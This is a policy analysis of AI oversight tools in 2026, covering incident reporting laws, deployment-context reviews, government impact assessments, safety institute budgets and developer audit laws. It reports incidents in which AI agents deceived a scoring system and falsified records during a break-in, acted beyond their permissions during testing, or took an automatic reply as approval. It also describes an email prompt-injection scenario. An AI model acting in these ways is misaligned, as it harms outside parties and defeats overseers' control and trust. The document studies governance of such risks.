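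A widely known incident can also fall outside the law. California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody had been killed or injured. The agents' attempts to deceive the scoring system and falsify their records came closest to the law's fourth category, but that category also requires an increase in catastrophic risk. The law's author, Scott Wiener, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom was wrong to veto his broader bill in 2024 and sign this one instead.

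OpenAI, which opposed the 2024 bill, now wants a stronger law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company asked the state to require developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, also concludes that California needs to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

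Proposals in Washington would cover more incidents. The AI Incident Reporting Act, which members of the House introduced on 25 June, would give developers seven days to report a serious incident to the Commerce Department. Such incidents could include a model trying to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist being shut down, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026), a Ukrainian news report. On that description, the bill could have covered the attack that began 16 days after its introduction.

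Anthropic's draft bill would also send reports to the Commerce Department, but it would override some state laws on incident reporting. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. An agency could therefore learn about an incident like the one at Hugging Face and still be unable to order a correction.

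In October, without waiting for Congress, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a reporting process. That month, NIST, the NSA and CISA published practices that cover near misses as well as incidents that harm nobody outside the company. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, keep records that are hard to tamper with, find the root cause and strengthen controls before restarting a system. Following these practices would address several of the problems at OpenAI, but they are voluntary.

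### Harm before release

A check at release would not have covered the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. Anthropic's models filed the visa applications and sent the police tip during testing. In these cases, the developer exposed outsiders to harm by testing or training the model, before any decision about its release.

Government testers had examined GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public could already use it, when agents running it joined the attack. But OpenAI was using the model internally with weaker safeguards than the version its customers used. Approval of the public version would not have covered this internal use unless the approval also set conditions for it.

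Testing can cause incidents, as OpenAI's did in July. Government testers face the same danger, as the unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's earlier cyber test showed. More testing therefore requires better containment, and a public institute should have to report its own incidents too.

*Certified Safe* recommended in 2024 that any regulation of frontier AI begin early in development and continue after deployment. The authorisation it proposed before training might have led a regulator to inspect OpenAI's containment. Incident rules could then have required OpenAI to pause after the June alert, but only if they covered near misses and an authority had the power to order a pause.

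### What incident regimes miss

With incident reporting and investigation, as with surveillance, governments usually learn from harm that has already happened. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious but limited, and the company found no tampering with the public models and data it hosts. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the break-in a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

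Reports also don't reliably show how common a problem is. Anthropic appears three times in the table above, but that does not mean its models behave worse than others. It may have searched its records more thoroughly or been more willing to publish what it found, and a company that monitors its models badly could have the best record because it misses incidents. To compare companies, investigators would need to know how many times each had run its models, with what internet access, and how well it had monitored them.

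Liability gives companies another reason not to report incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, information that someone suing the company would want. Aviation law manages this conflict by barring the NTSB's conclusions from damages cases while letting victims sue using other evidence. AI law could similarly protect prompt reports of accidental near misses, but not companies that hide incidents or ignore repeated warnings.

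## What would a review of the setting in which AI is used examine?

In some 2026 incidents, the setting mattered as much as the model. Anthropic's model could file real visa applications only because it could reach the real website, and OpenAI's model could be far less likely to attack the computers around it in the ordinary ChatGPT setup. A deployment-context review would look for such differences in access and setup before an organisation puts a model to work.

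### One model in three settings

Suppose a government institute tests a new model before release. The model does well on medical questions, uses software tools reliably and refuses most harmful requests. A technology company then offers it to the public as a chatbot. A hospital uses it to sort emergency patients by urgency (triage). A water utility runs it as an agent with access to the systems that monitor and control a treatment plant.

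These three cases are invented illustrations. The table lists what the institute's test would leave unknown about each.

| Unknown | Public chatbot | Hospital triage software | Water utility agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Anyone, including children and people in distress | Busy nurses, some new to the hospital | A few plant operators |
| Data | Whatever people type, which may leave out an important symptom | Patient records that may be incomplete or out of date | Sensor readings, some from faulty sensors |
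| Permissions | Usually only to reply | To suggest an order for patients, or to change the queue itself | To read the plant's data, or also to change pumps and chemical doses |
| Connected tools | Web search and a memory of past conversations | The hospital's records system | Control software, maintenance logs and email |
| Human checks | None before the user reads the answer | A nurse may confirm every rating, or only those that look odd | An operator may approve every change, or only large ones |
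| Fallback | The user can call a doctor, if they realise they should | Staff go back to sorting patients themselves | Operators run the plant by hand, if enough of them still know how |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly the user | A patient who may not know that the hospital used AI | Everyone who drinks the water |

Human checks can greatly change the hospital's risk. Suppose the hospital sees 50 urgent patients a day and the model wrongly rates 2% of them as non-urgent, or about one a day. If nurses assess every patient themselves and catch nine in ten of these mistakes, one gets through every ten days. If they come to trust the software and catch only half, one gets through every two days, which is five times as often, even though the model's accuracy hasn't changed.

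At the water utility, a reviewer would probably start with permissions. An agent that can only read sensor data might write a misleading report, while one that can also change the chlorine dose could endanger a whole town with the same mistake. If the agent can read email, an attacker could hide instructions to it in a message that looks like a supplier's invoice. The reviewer would also need to see how approval works in practice, because GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automatic reply as permission in UK AISI's simulation.

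The chatbot has the fewest permissions but is the hardest to review in advance, because the company cannot list everyone who will use it or what they will ask. A reviewer would learn more from usage data collected after release.

### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, questions about AI safety are meaningless without a specified context. For example, a phishing email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so a developer could stop the model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

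They make the same argument about biological weapons. Most of the questions a terrorist would ask are about biology in general, so a model that could never help a terrorist would have to refuse all help with bioengineering. They conclude that defences against misuse should mostly be outside the model, like the scanners that already block phishing emails whether a person or a machine wrote them.

Narayanan and Kapoor still support red-teaming, but they want red teams to find out what new things attackers can do, so that others can prepare. They think it is pointless to ask whether someone can misuse a model, since "the answer is always yes". They want outsiders to lead the red-teaming, because a developer that discovers a dangerous use it cannot prevent would have to admit to releasing the model anyway.

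The essay allows for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. It is mainly about misuse, and its authors think their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. This limits how far it supports reviewing the settings where AI is used. Criminals will not submit a phishing operation for inspection, so the essay's remedy is better email security. The case for reviewing how hospitals and water utilities use AI depends more on preventing accidents.

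Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, come closer to making that case. The authors, all at Google DeepMind, borrow from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how equipment, people and procedures interact instead of checking each part separately. They propose evaluating AI at three layers, which the triage example can illustrate:

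- **Capability.** Does the model rate urgency correctly when it has a complete patient record?
- **Human interaction.** Do nurses understand its ratings, and do they notice when it is wrong? Does it work equally well for different groups of staff and patients?
- **Systemic impact.** What happens to care across the hospital? For example, managers might cut triage staff because the software seems reliable, leaving nobody to take over when it fails.

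Evaluators can study all three layers at the same time. Some effects at the third layer appear only once many people use a system, but forecasts and experience with similar technologies can give early signs of them.

The DeepMind team also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI it knew of up to October 2023. Most were at the capability layer, and few examined human interaction or systemic impact. The team warned that its collection was probably incomplete, and the field has grown since. But CAISI's workshops pointed to a similar gap in research on human interaction more than two years later.

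Safety engineers usually start with the setting in which a system will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of self-driving vehicles, which engineers assess for particular road layouts, speed limits and weather, and calls this approach "downstream" safety. Work on frontier models is mostly "upstream", because it considers dangers that do not depend on a particular application, such as whether a model could evade human control.

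### What evaluation experts said

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) drew on conversations with 16 experts from model developers, evaluation companies, universities and civil society groups. Many said it was hard to tell from a test result how a model would perform in real use. Organisations that wanted to deploy a model therefore struggled to connect the developer's tests with the harms their own product might cause.

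One academic thought that an organisation using a model for something important had to do its own evaluation, unless an earlier test was a good enough guide to that use, which it often was not. Another expert said that testing AI for every purpose at once was unusual. Evaluators in aviation, nuclear energy and healthcare concentrate on problems that could matter in the situations where people will use the technology.

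The experts disagreed about how much better evaluation could get. Some doubted that anyone could set meaningful risk thresholds for anything but a narrow use, while others thought it possible with more research. One researcher was sceptical of regulation based on tests when even the people who build them did not agree on what the tests measured.

The institute recommended evaluations designed for particular uses and particular regulators' needs. It also wanted regulators to have the power to block both unsafe models and unsafe applications, so it was not proposing to replace one kind of review with the other. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common these views were, but the interviewees included people who built and sold the tests.

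### Canada's questionnaire

Canada requires its federal departments to review their own automated systems. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers any system that makes an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. Before the system is used, the responsible official must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result.

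The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points. Questions about data account for 55 points, questions about the effects on people for 52, and questions about the algorithm itself for only 15. Officials must consider, for example, whether a decision is reversible, how long its effects last, and whether the system serves people with disabilities.

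Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover measures to reduce the risk, such as consultation, records of decisions and a way to appeal. If a department earns at least 80% of these points, it can take 15% off its risk score. The final percentage puts the system at one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact.

Suppose a system scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53%, which makes it Level III (high impact). If its safeguards earned 62 points, its risk score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and it would be Level II, but if they earned 61, the score would stay at 90.

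The level determines what the department must do next, including how much human involvement a decision needs. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for systems at Levels II, III and IV. Departments complete the assessment when they start designing a system and again before they use it, then review it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The score is less reliable because officials who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the fewest points. On the risk questions, a department that knows little about its supplier's software can therefore get a lower score than one that has investigated it thoroughly. Publication gives outsiders a chance to notice this, but the department still scores itself.

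### American rules for federal agencies

In 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, a memorandum known as M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, but kept much of the earlier memo's structure.

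M-25-21 applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights, safety or access to services, among other things. An agency that uses such a system must:

1. test it before use, in a way that reflects the results expected in the real world;
2. assess its purpose, data, costs and possible effects on the public;
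3. monitor it for harm and for changes in the system or its setting;
4. train the people who operate it;
5. provide human oversight and, where practicable, a failsafe;
6. give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
7. let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the impact assessment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. The agency must stop using a system that does not comply, and it needs no new legal power to do so.

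The rules would cover triage software at a federal veterans' hospital. OMB presumes that AI for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment is high-impact when it is a principal basis for an agency's decision. It presumes the same about AI used in the safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure. But the memorandum applies only to federal agencies, so a city water utility, a private hospital or the company behind a public chatbot would not have to follow it.

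Within government, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". Small, temporary pilots are also exempt if they meet certain conditions. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) notes that the 2025 rules dropped the earlier requirements to notify the public in plain language and to let people opt out of some AI decisions. Agencies also have more freedom to decide how often to reassess a system.

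### Do agencies follow the rules?

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from agencies' own reports. According to the CIO Council's *AI in Action*, by mid-December 2024 agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of the AI uses that could affect rights or safety, and independent evaluations for more than 70%.

The public record for 2025 is much less complete. In that year's inventory, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses of AI, 445 of them high-impact. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required information about managing risk. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a tally by a little-known website, counted 45 high-impact uses with testing in place and 37 with a completed impact assessment. Agencies had given no answer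 about either testing or impact assessments for about 71% of the high-impact uses.

These figures do not show that compliance collapsed between 2024 and 2025, because the definition of a risky use changed and an agency that leaves a box empty may still have done the work. Agencies had to publish their inventories by late January 2026 but had until April to comply with the new rules. Some were late. FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement* reports that parts of the Justice Department had not completed their assessments as the deadline approached.

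An agency can also avoid the requirements by deciding that a use is not high-impact. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April deadline, and that some removed the high-impact label from certain uses. Agencies also listed 110 uses that they had judged not to be high-impact, although OMB presumes that uses in that category are.

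Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that agencies had downgraded 32 of them, including software that helps FBI field offices decide which threats to deal with first. Agencies upgraded eight others. They justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who helped write the Biden administration's rules, told FedScoop that this test is hard to apply because AI often informs a person who then decides. It would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. A hospital could say its nurses make every triage decision, even if they almost always accept the software's rating. Under M-25-21, a use can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees it, but agencies apply the test themselves.

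Compliance was also poor under earlier rules. Langevin cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that federal AI policies required. In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute found that many approaches to governing public-sector AI still relied on self-assessment and voluntary disclosure, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026).

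### Medical devices and industrial systems

In the United States, the FDA regulates much of the software sold for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device. The company must state the product's intended use, including the condition and the patients it is for. In 2018, for example, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The company had tested it on 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the setting where doctors would use it.

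Most AI devices face a lighter review, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, often without a new clinical trial. A December 2022 change in the law also lets the FDA approve a plan for future updates in advance, so the company does not need to apply again for each one. Model testers have no comparable way to deal with updates.

Device review covers the product, not each hospital that buys it, so it would not reveal whether one hospital had too few nurses to check the ratings. Whether a product is reviewed at all depends on what the company says it is for. A general-purpose chatbot is not normally reviewed if its developer does not offer it for diagnosis, even if many people ask it about their symptoms.

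There is advice on using AI in industrial systems such as water treatment, but no comparable approval. In December 2025, CISA and agencies in several other countries published principles for using AI in the systems that run industrial equipment. The principles include keeping people involved in oversight and planning for failure. A utility that buys an AI agent could also use some of the American agencies' October 2026 practices, though these were written for organisations that train or evaluate agents.

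### Why few outsiders review settings

The number of deployments is the most obvious obstacle. One person spending two weeks reviewing each of the 3,600 uses that American agencies listed would need about 150 years. A review of one hospital also mainly helps that hospital, while a model test can inform everyone who uses the model.

Reviewers could reduce their work by focusing on high-impact uses and grouping similar ones. M-25-21 encourages agencies to simplify approvals for uses with similar settings and risks. But hospitals with the same software can have very different staffing, so someone would have to check local arrangements.

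Responsibility is also divided. The FDA may regulate the triage software, while health authorities oversee the hospital and environmental regulators oversee drinking water quality. None of them is responsible for the model that all three organisations in the example use. If the developer released a faulty update, each regulator might see only a small part of the problem. The British government prefers to regulate AI through existing bodies. One advantage is that a health regulator understands hospitals, but the approach leaves this gap.

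The organisation that builds a model into its product may also know too little about the model. Brookings found that contractors had helped develop 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave this information. M-25-21 directs agencies without access to the code, model or data to query the system and study its answers, or to give the supplier test data to run. Both methods can reveal mistakes, but not their causes or the changes a supplier is planning.

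Another reason, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, is that treating safety as a property of the model is convenient. A company can test its model and decide whether to release it, and if a safety guarantee fails, it is clear whom to blame. When safety also depends on the hospital, the software supplier and the nurse, it is much harder to decide who should be liable for a mistake.

### Abilities that are dangerous in any setting

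Suppose the model in the example could also guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The hospital's reviewers would have no reason to look for this ability, and might rightly conclude that the triage software was safe for patients. A terrorist could use the public chatbot or a stolen copy of the model without submitting the plan for review. A test of the model itself could find the ability before the hospital or a terrorist had access.

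This is a good reason to keep testing models, but not a reason to avoid reviewing settings too. Cullen (2024) argues in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the wider system or the place where people use it. M-25-21 combines the two, since testing before use is the first of its seven requirements.

Narayanan and Kapoor might reply that the biology test would reveal little, because in 2024 they thought information on creating pathogens was already easy to find and the hard part was the laboratory work. Whether that remains true depends on how much a particular model helps, which testers can measure. The essay itself says red teams should warn the public if AI becomes able to automate a complex cyberattack. UK AISI's Zero Energy test provided such a warning. Officials then advised taking vulnerable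 old systems offline, which is a defence outside the model, as the essay recommends.

The water utility could use the same test results. If it learned that its model could carry out a simulated attack on industrial equipment, it might give the agent read-only access and keep it off the network that controls the pumps. The utility would still have to check for itself whether its operators could run the plant by hand.

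## Did the alternatives really receive less attention?

Canada's questionnaire and the American rules on high-impact AI apply across whole governments, so governments did not ignore the alternatives to model testing. Budgets, staff numbers, published work and new laws are rough measures of whether the alternatives received less attention than testing.

### British budgets

DSIT, the department that runs UK AISI, allocated the institute £66 million for the 2025–26 financial year (DSIT, 2025). DSIT later planned to give it £60 million a year until 2029–30 to maintain its current operations. Existing regulators got much less money specifically for AI. In February 2024, ministers announced £10 million to prepare them and train their staff (UK government, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*).

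The government added more money for AI in its October 2026 Budget, and some of it was for work other than testing.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Period or announcement | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Model Taskforce, UK AISI's predecessor | £100 million | Announced April 2023 | At first, mainly building and adopting AI models |
| Existing regulators | £10 million | Announced February 2024 | Preparing and training staff |
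| UK AISI | £66 million | 2025–26 | Testing, research, grants and staff |
| UK AISI | £60 million a year | 2026–27 to 2029–30 | Maintaining current operations |
| UK AISI | £120 million extra | Announced October 2026 | Expanding the institute's funding |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Announced October 2026 | Investigating and responding to incidents caused by rogue AI agents |
| Research on AI and work | £10 million a year | Announced October 2026 | Understanding how AI will change jobs and industry |

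In 2025–26 alone, UK AISI received more than six times the £10 million that ministers had offered all the existing regulators together. But this comparison exaggerates the difference in attention, because the £10 million supplemented the budgets, staff and legal powers the regulators already had. The data protection regulator, for example, pays for investigations into companies' use of AI from its ordinary budget, while the institute had to pay for all its researchers and computing from its allocation.

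UK AISI also funds work other than testing. Its £5 million Challenge Fund offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project for work such as protecting critical systems from failure, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*.

The unit for rogue agents, described in Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), is the clearest sign that British priorities were widening. The unit's main purpose is to investigate incidents, and its £40 million is a third of the extra money for UK AISI. The research on jobs, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), is closer to post-market surveillance, because it is about how organisations' use of AI affects people.

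techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) lists more than £415 million for AI security in the same Budget. UK AISI's £120 million is about 29% of that. The rest includes £165 million for biosecurity and £130 million for two cyber defence programmes. Part of the biosecurity money will pay for a laboratory that uses AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. These programmes are not oversight of AI companies, but they are the kind of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

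### American budgets

CAISI, the federal government's main AI testing agency, has only $10 million a year. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that a proposed state register of AI auditors would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, as estimated by the agency that would run it. The legislature later changed the bill, so the final register may cost more or less.

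Comparing CAISI with federal regulators is harder. FDA staff review medical software that uses AI, and officials in many agencies track their agencies' own uses of AI. Most of these people also do other work, so an agency's total budget would greatly overstate its spending on AI, while a budget labelled "AI" might leave most of it out. Reviewing a device's clinical evidence also requires different staff and equipment from attacking a model's safeguards, so spending more on one does not mean officials consider it more important.

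CAISI's budget shows that testing became the default without the American government spending much on it, but not that Washington neglected the alternatives.

### What the institutes produced

The institutes' work falls into roughly four types:

- **Model tests** measure a model's abilities, behaviour or resistance to misuse.
- **Safeguards research** looks for better ways to prevent misuse or loss of control.
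- **Incident work** collects, investigates or applies lessons from failures.
- **Studies of use** examine what people do with AI after its release and how it affects them.

UK AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models and has over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT's annual report for 2025–26. In the US, CAISI reports more than 40 evaluations, but that is not necessarily more testing, because one model can go through several evaluations.

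The British annual report also offers a small sample of what the department thinks is worth mentioning. Its summary of the institute's progress has five items: the tests, access agreements with developers, the Inspect testing software, a report on trends in frontier AI, and staff growth. The first three are directly about testing, and the trends report draws heavily on test results. None of the five is mainly about incidents or how people use AI.

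The institutes and NIST also did substantial work of other kinds, including CAISI's study of monitoring, the October 2026 practices on incidents, and UK AISI's guidance on training and evaluation. But the incident work came after the break-in at Hugging Face, nearly three years after the British institute opened.

Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) similarly concluded in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a study for the think tank IAPS, that safety evaluations were at the centre of the early institutes' work. They grouped the British, American and Japanese institutes together because all three were technical government bodies with a mandate for advanced AI safety and no regulatory powers. The institutes' three main functions, research, standards and international cooperation, all supported the evaluations.

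Counting published reports would be less reliable than this comparison of functions. UK AISI withholds some of its results, and the White House halted publication of CAISI's reports, so a count of reports since then would make it look as if CAISI had almost stopped testing.

### An international network of testers

Japan opened its institute in February 2024, three months after Britain and the United States announced theirs. South Korea and Singapore introduced institutes at the Seoul summit that May, and other countries announced similar plans. Tech Policy Press' *From Safety to Innovation* quotes the IAPS study, which describes the institutes as the first "institutional models of AI governance" that different governments had adopted in a similar form.

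Officials and technical experts from nine countries and the European Union first met as a network in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding statement, agreed in Seoul, called for institutes whose work would fit together and for a shared understanding of AI safety. But it included no specific goals or plan for achieving this, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The mission statement launched in San Francisco covered research, testing and guidance, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*.

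Of the network's ten members, only the EU's AI Office had regulatory authority, according to Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* says that the AI Office and Singapore's centre both had broader remits than the British model and had to balance safety with goals such as encouraging innovation. It also warns that some institutes' visible work may not match their stated goals. Many institutes were still being set up, so joining the network did not prove that a country was testing models.

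Membership is also a poor guide to the rest of a country's policy. Canada, for instance, belongs to the network but also has its compulsory questionnaire for federal departments.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

In 2026 Illinois passed SB 315, which requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) calls it the only American AI law with a third-party audit requirement.

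The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some companies to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The requirement applies to companies that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and that, with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. The framework must cover the company's capability thresholds, its security for unreleased models, its response to incidents, and the risks of using models internally.

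The auditor then checks whether the company has followed its framework and met the law's related requirements. The company must provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, but it can require the auditor to read them on company premises or limit the auditor's note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

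Unlike a government model test, the Illinois audit examines the developer rather than the model. Suppose a company promises in its framework to delay any model that exceeds a threshold for helping with biological weapons. The auditor would check whether the company ran the promised tests and acted on the results. If the company had set the threshold dangerously high, it could pass the audit with a model that would alarm government testers. The law firm Akerman points out that the law does not empower Illinois to judge which models are good or bad.

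However, an auditor can find problems that a model test would miss. For example, an auditor could examine how OpenAI handled the alert it received before the break-in at Hugging Face, and whether the company followed its own rules. The Illinois law also requires summaries, normally every three months, of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could give officials information about a model long before its release.

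Companies that skip the audit or break their own framework face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and a much smaller share for the largest developers, so publicity may matter more than the fine.

The law also requires registration. From January 2027, a large developer cannot develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, but officials do not have to find a model safe before the company can proceed.

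### California's auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a way to approve "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency has until January 2028 to set the application requirements and criteria, and must consider each organisation's expertise and independence. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states explicitly that developers do not have to hire one of these organisations to develop or deploy a model. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, also describes the framework as voluntary.

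A developer might still volunteer for an audit because the law gives audits some weight in lawsuits. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an auditor's compliance with one of the law's standards is relevant evidence, although it does not decide the case.

AB 1405 regulates the auditors. The agency must create a public register by January 2029, after which unregistered auditors cannot offer or carry out audits the law covers. Auditors cannot negotiate a job with the company they are auditing. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general, according to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

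These laws could make compulsory audits easier to introduce later. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification, and two members of Congress have published a draft bill that would require audits of large developers. For now, California has made rules for auditors but does not require developers to hire them.

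### Regulators that already existed

Counting only AI safety institutes also leaves out older regulators, which may oversee AI under headings such as privacy, consumer protection or medicine. The FDA authorised the eye-disease software IDx-DR five years before either government announced an AI safety institute. A search for "frontier AI" in the FDA's records would probably miss that decision.

Britain deliberately relied on existing regulators. In February 2024, ministers asked the main ones to explain how they were responding to AI, according to the UK government's *Regulators’ strategic approaches to AI* (2024). The European Audiovisual Observatory mentions the data protection authority, the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Competition and Markets Authority. Their work can cover the settings where people use AI.

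These regulators had legal powers over parts of the economy where organisations were already using AI, so their work counts against the claim that Britain's whole approach to AI was to ask companies for early access to models. However, a strategy document does not show how many products a regulator inspected or how many problems it fixed.

### Testing by institutes, other tools in law

The evidence supports the claim that testing dominated the new institutes, but not that it dominated national policy as a whole. Existing regulators dealt with many uses of AI, and legislators increasingly chose audits, incident reporting and other duties for developers.

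But many of these duties still had little practical effect on frontier models in December 2026. Illinois would not require its first annual audits until 2028, and California had until 2029 to open its register of auditors. The British and American institutes had already been testing models for more than two years.
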